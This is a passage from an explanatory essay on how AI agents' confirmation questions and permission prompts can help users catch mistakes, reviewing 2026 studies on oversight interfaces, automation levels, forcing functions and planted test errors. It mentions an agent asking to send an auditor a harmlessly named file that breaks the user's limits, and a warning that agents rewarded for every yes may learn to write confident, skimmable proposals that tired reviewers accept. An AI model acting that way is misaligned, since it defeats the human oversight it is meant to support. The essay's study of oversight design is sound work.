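The four extra words let her catch both mistakes. But naming a detail doesn't make people check it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analyses users' accounts of agents going wrong, proposes interfaces that help users examine how an agent has interpreted a task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface of this kind that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. They were checking finished work, so a question asked before the work starts might do better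 or worse.

The manager may also have forgotten who is on sales-all. The next version states the consequences and says whether she can reverse them:

> "I'll permanently delete the 14 old drafts and email the Q3 PDF to the 45 people on sales-all, including nine outside contractors. I can't undo either. Sound right?"

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested the effect of stating an action's consequences in permission prompts. In one scenario, a user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a harmlessly named file that it had built from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 proposals, half of which broke the user's limits.

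| What the prompt showed | Approved proposals that broke the limits | Approved harmless proposals | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

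Adding facts accounted for most of the improvement, but it doubled the time people needed. Putting the consequence in one statement may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. The single statement didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 bad proposals whether they saw the log or the statement. The study didn't vary whether an action could be undone. The case for telling users when it can't be is simply that they have more reason to look closely at something permanent.

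The agent should also give the strongest alternative reading, here that "the team" could mean the sales group. This gives someone who is inclined to agree a reason the proposal could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which explaining why an AI chose one option over a plausible alternative reduced overreliance. That support is indirect because the research concerns explanations of an AI's choices, not confirmation questions. The alternative also has to be plausible, since "Or did you mean the whole company?" would only make sales-all look sensible.

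Two problems remain. Accepting takes one click while correcting takes a sentence, and a single yes covers two unrelated decisions. The final version fixes both:

> 1. "Who should get the Q3 report? I plan to email the PDF to sales-all (45 people, nine of them outside contractors). The sales group (8 people, all employees) would also fit. I can't unsend it." Buttons: Send to sales-all / Send to the sales group / Someone else
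> 2. "What should happen to the 14 old drafts? I plan to delete them permanently, and six have no other copy. I could archive them instead." Buttons: Delete / Archive / Something else

The question is now part confirmation and part menu. A typed "yes" no longer answers it, so a manager who replies "yes" shows that she hasn't read it.

The final version has 74 words, compared with 11 in the first, and takes about 16 seconds longer to read. In the cost model, which uses invented numbers, the guess is right 80% of the time and a missed mistake wastes 600 seconds. The longer version then saves time overall if it raises her chance of catching a mistake by at least 14 percentage points. If the guess is nearly always right, the longer version takes more time than it saves.

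### One decision at a time

The best test of splitting a job into separate decisions comes from programming. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that asks programmers a series of yes/no questions before it writes any code. For software that manages academic conferences, it might ask "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" The assistant gives a reason for each answer, links to the relevant code and leaves room for a comment. A programmer can answer yes and add that reviewers shouldn't see the authors' names either. The answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank.

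These questions ask the user to judge one specific possibility instead of composing an answer, but they aren't quite confirmation questions because they don't show which answer Aporia would choose.

Fourteen programmers spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 on another with Claude Code, which drew up a plan and only occasionally asked questions. Both assistants ran on the same model. Afterwards, the programmers described from memory the rules their software enforced, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the code. The programmers got 12.1% of the rules they described wrong after using Claude Code, compared with 4.7% after using Aporia. They also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, without reporting significantly more effort.

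One participant realised only while describing the Claude Code version that "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." The Decision Bank was the most popular feature, and three people used it to change an earlier answer.

In trial runs of earlier versions of Aporia, people found writing out every answer too much work, and yes/no questions with an optional comment suited them better. Too many questions at once overwhelmed them and too few left them idle, so the researchers settled on five at a time.

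The comparison with Claude Code can't show that the yes/no form was responsible, because Aporia also asked far more questions, kept the list and generated tests for each decision. Splitting decisions didn't guarantee that participants thought about each one. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Another would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it because Aporia pointed out that the existing code already had one. Some found questions irrelevant or too obvious, and many said they would prefer an ordinary agent for small edits or when they had clear goals.

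An agent can ask about separate decisions in a single interruption, as long as the user can answer each question independently. The manager's agent, for example, can show her both questions together.

### Waiting for a yes or going ahead unless stopped

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in a report on undersea robots. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts without consulting anyone. The middle levels matter most for confirmation questions. The table follows a version of the scale that Sheridan and two colleagues published in 2000.

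| Level | What the computer does | Sales-report version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Suggests an action | "You could send the PDF to the sales group." |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | "I'll send it to the sales group, sound right?" |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to stop it | "Sending to the sales group in 30 seconds. Cancel?" |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the human | "I sent it to the sales group." |
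| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only if asked | Nothing, unless she asks |

A confirmation question is at level 5. A stated assumption is at level 6 if the agent leaves time to object, and closer to level 7 if it starts at once. At level 6, the manager's silence has the same effect as a yes. Waiting for her approval doesn't ensure that she checks the plan, as the airline pilots who agreed to faulty instructions showed, but it does ensure that the email won't go out before she answers.

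An agent that goes ahead unless stopped also requires the user to watch. In interviews, Zhou and colleagues found that people using current agents had to keep watching to catch errors as they happened, and easily missed them if they looked away. One participant said of having to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself." People were happy with fewer checks when the agent was accurate.

If the manager can easily reverse an action, it is often better for the agent to act, state its assumption and offer an undo button than to ask a question. Suppose the agent archives the drafts and posts a notice. She takes 3 seconds to read it, and 40 seconds to undo the move and explain what she wanted if the guess was wrong. If the agent guesses right 80% of the time and she catches every mistake, the notice takes her 3 + 0.2 × 40 = 11 seconds on average. A carefully checked confirmation question also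 takes 11 seconds in the time model, but it interrupts her and holds up the work.

Undo works less well for the email. If she sees the notice in time in half of cases, and spots the wrong recipients in half of those, she stops only a quarter of the mistakes. The average loss is then 95 seconds, compared with 68 for a confirmation question where she catches half. Undo works only if she notices the mistake while she can still reverse it, and before other people or later steps rely on the result. So the agent should archive the drafts with an undo button, and ask only about the recipients.

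Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, similarly propose that permission prompts match the user's involvement to the risk. They found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems asked users to approve individual actions, and none adjusted its requests to the risk in the way they recommend. They haven't tested the proposal.

Anthropic's scale for grading past sessions could also help rank actions for this purpose. On this scale, a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm across a company scores 10. Claude Code's auto mode already moves between levels of automation. Safe actions go ahead, but if the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the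 user.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think as they decide, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

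Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
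| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also led people to reject some good advice.

The paper has weaker evidence than its abstract implies for its often-cited finding that people liked the most effective designs least. Average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were slightly but not significantly lower with forcing, and the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another. The claim rests on correlations showing that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. People did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

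Forcing can also use up the time that a confirmation question saves. With a 30-second wait, a correct proposal takes 35 seconds in the cost model, nearly as long as the 40-second open question. If the manager has to say who "the team" is before she sees the agent's guess, she is answering an open question. These designs therefore suit a few serious decisions.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing on plans written by a language model. In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed, either by choosing from a list or in their own words. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

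The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load. Ghosh and colleagues found that combining it with the what-if question may not help and may even be harmful. People thought the what-if question was more helpful, so users' opinions are a poor guide to which prompt works. The interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* listed the agent's assumptions, but this didn't make people more accurate. Working out an assumption may help more than reading one, but the two studies used different tasks.

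### Remedies without tests

In their August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi collect many more remedies. They argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skills that oversight requires, and they recommend "strategic friction", meaning deliberate effort at important moments.

Some of Mitchell and colleagues' suggestions already have experimental support. Buçinca and colleagues tested designs in which people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose when to see it. Asking "what assumption does this approval rest on?" resembles the successful prompt in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. But Mitchell and colleagues don't test their programme as a whole, and much of it concerns how organisations schedule and train the people who oversee agents, through enforced breaks, rotating duties and regular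 practice without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring users' behaviour for signs of inattention, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or a user who disagrees less as a session goes on. One of their new proposals is to track whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. Each of these signals can have an innocent explanation. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a manager who knows that her employer tracks review times can leave the question open while she does something else.

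The same paper warns that if developers treat every yes as a success when training an agent, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed proposals that tired people accept. A better reward would count a yes only if the user didn't later reverse it.

### Checking that the question works

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports, from a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, that users often don't notice their own lapses in oversight, so asking them whether they paid attention isn't enough to catch them.

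A better measure is the share of wrong proposals that the user corrects when asked. Suppose an agent asks 200 confirmation questions. The user corrects 18 proposals and approves the rest, but later reverses 12 of those because they were wrong. She caught 18 of 30 known errors, or 60%. If another 15 errors are never discovered, the true figure is 40%, so estimates based on later reversals tend to be too high. They can also be too low, because some people reverse a decision only after changing their minds. Developers should therefore ask users why they reversed a decision.

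Planting proposals that are known to be wrong avoids the problem of hidden errors. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and suggest that missing one could trigger a break or retraining for the reviewer. The planted mistakes should resemble the agent's real ones. For example, a proposal to use sales-all would test whether the manager catches a mistake her agent is likely to make, while a proposal to delete all the company's files would test only whether she notices something absurd.

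A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. A user who catches six out of ten could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Measuring a rate near 60% to within ten points takes roughly 90 planted errors, so the method is better for comparing two wordings across many users than for judging individuals.

One objection is that a planted proposal deceives the user. The agent appears to be planning something that it isn't, and it matters little to her whether the model or the surrounding software wrote the false text. She may feel tricked, waste time correcting a mistake that never existed, or later dismiss a real and alarming proposal as another test.

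Part of this objection doesn't apply to Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, because its paid testers had agreed to be evaluated and their approvals did no harm. But the sales manager is doing her job and hasn't agreed to be evaluated this way.

Some airport X-ray machines test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into pictures of real bags. The screeners know that this happens, but not when, and the machine identifies each fake image immediately afterward. An agent's developer could similarly test users who have agreed to it by occasionally asking them to confirm a planted wrong action. The developer could reveal each test immediately, make sure that a yes never carries out the action, and withhold individual results from employers. People who know about the tests will probably check more carefully than usual, so the results would show how well a question works with an alert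 user.

An agent can also check a yes without deception. Kasibatla and colleagues asked programmers to describe what they had built without looking at the code. Similarly, after a yes, an agent could hide its proposal and ask, "Before I send this, who is it going to?" Open questions take effort to answer, so the agent would have to do this rarely. But if a manager who just approved 45 recipients answers "my eight salespeople," the agent can catch the mistake before the email goes out.
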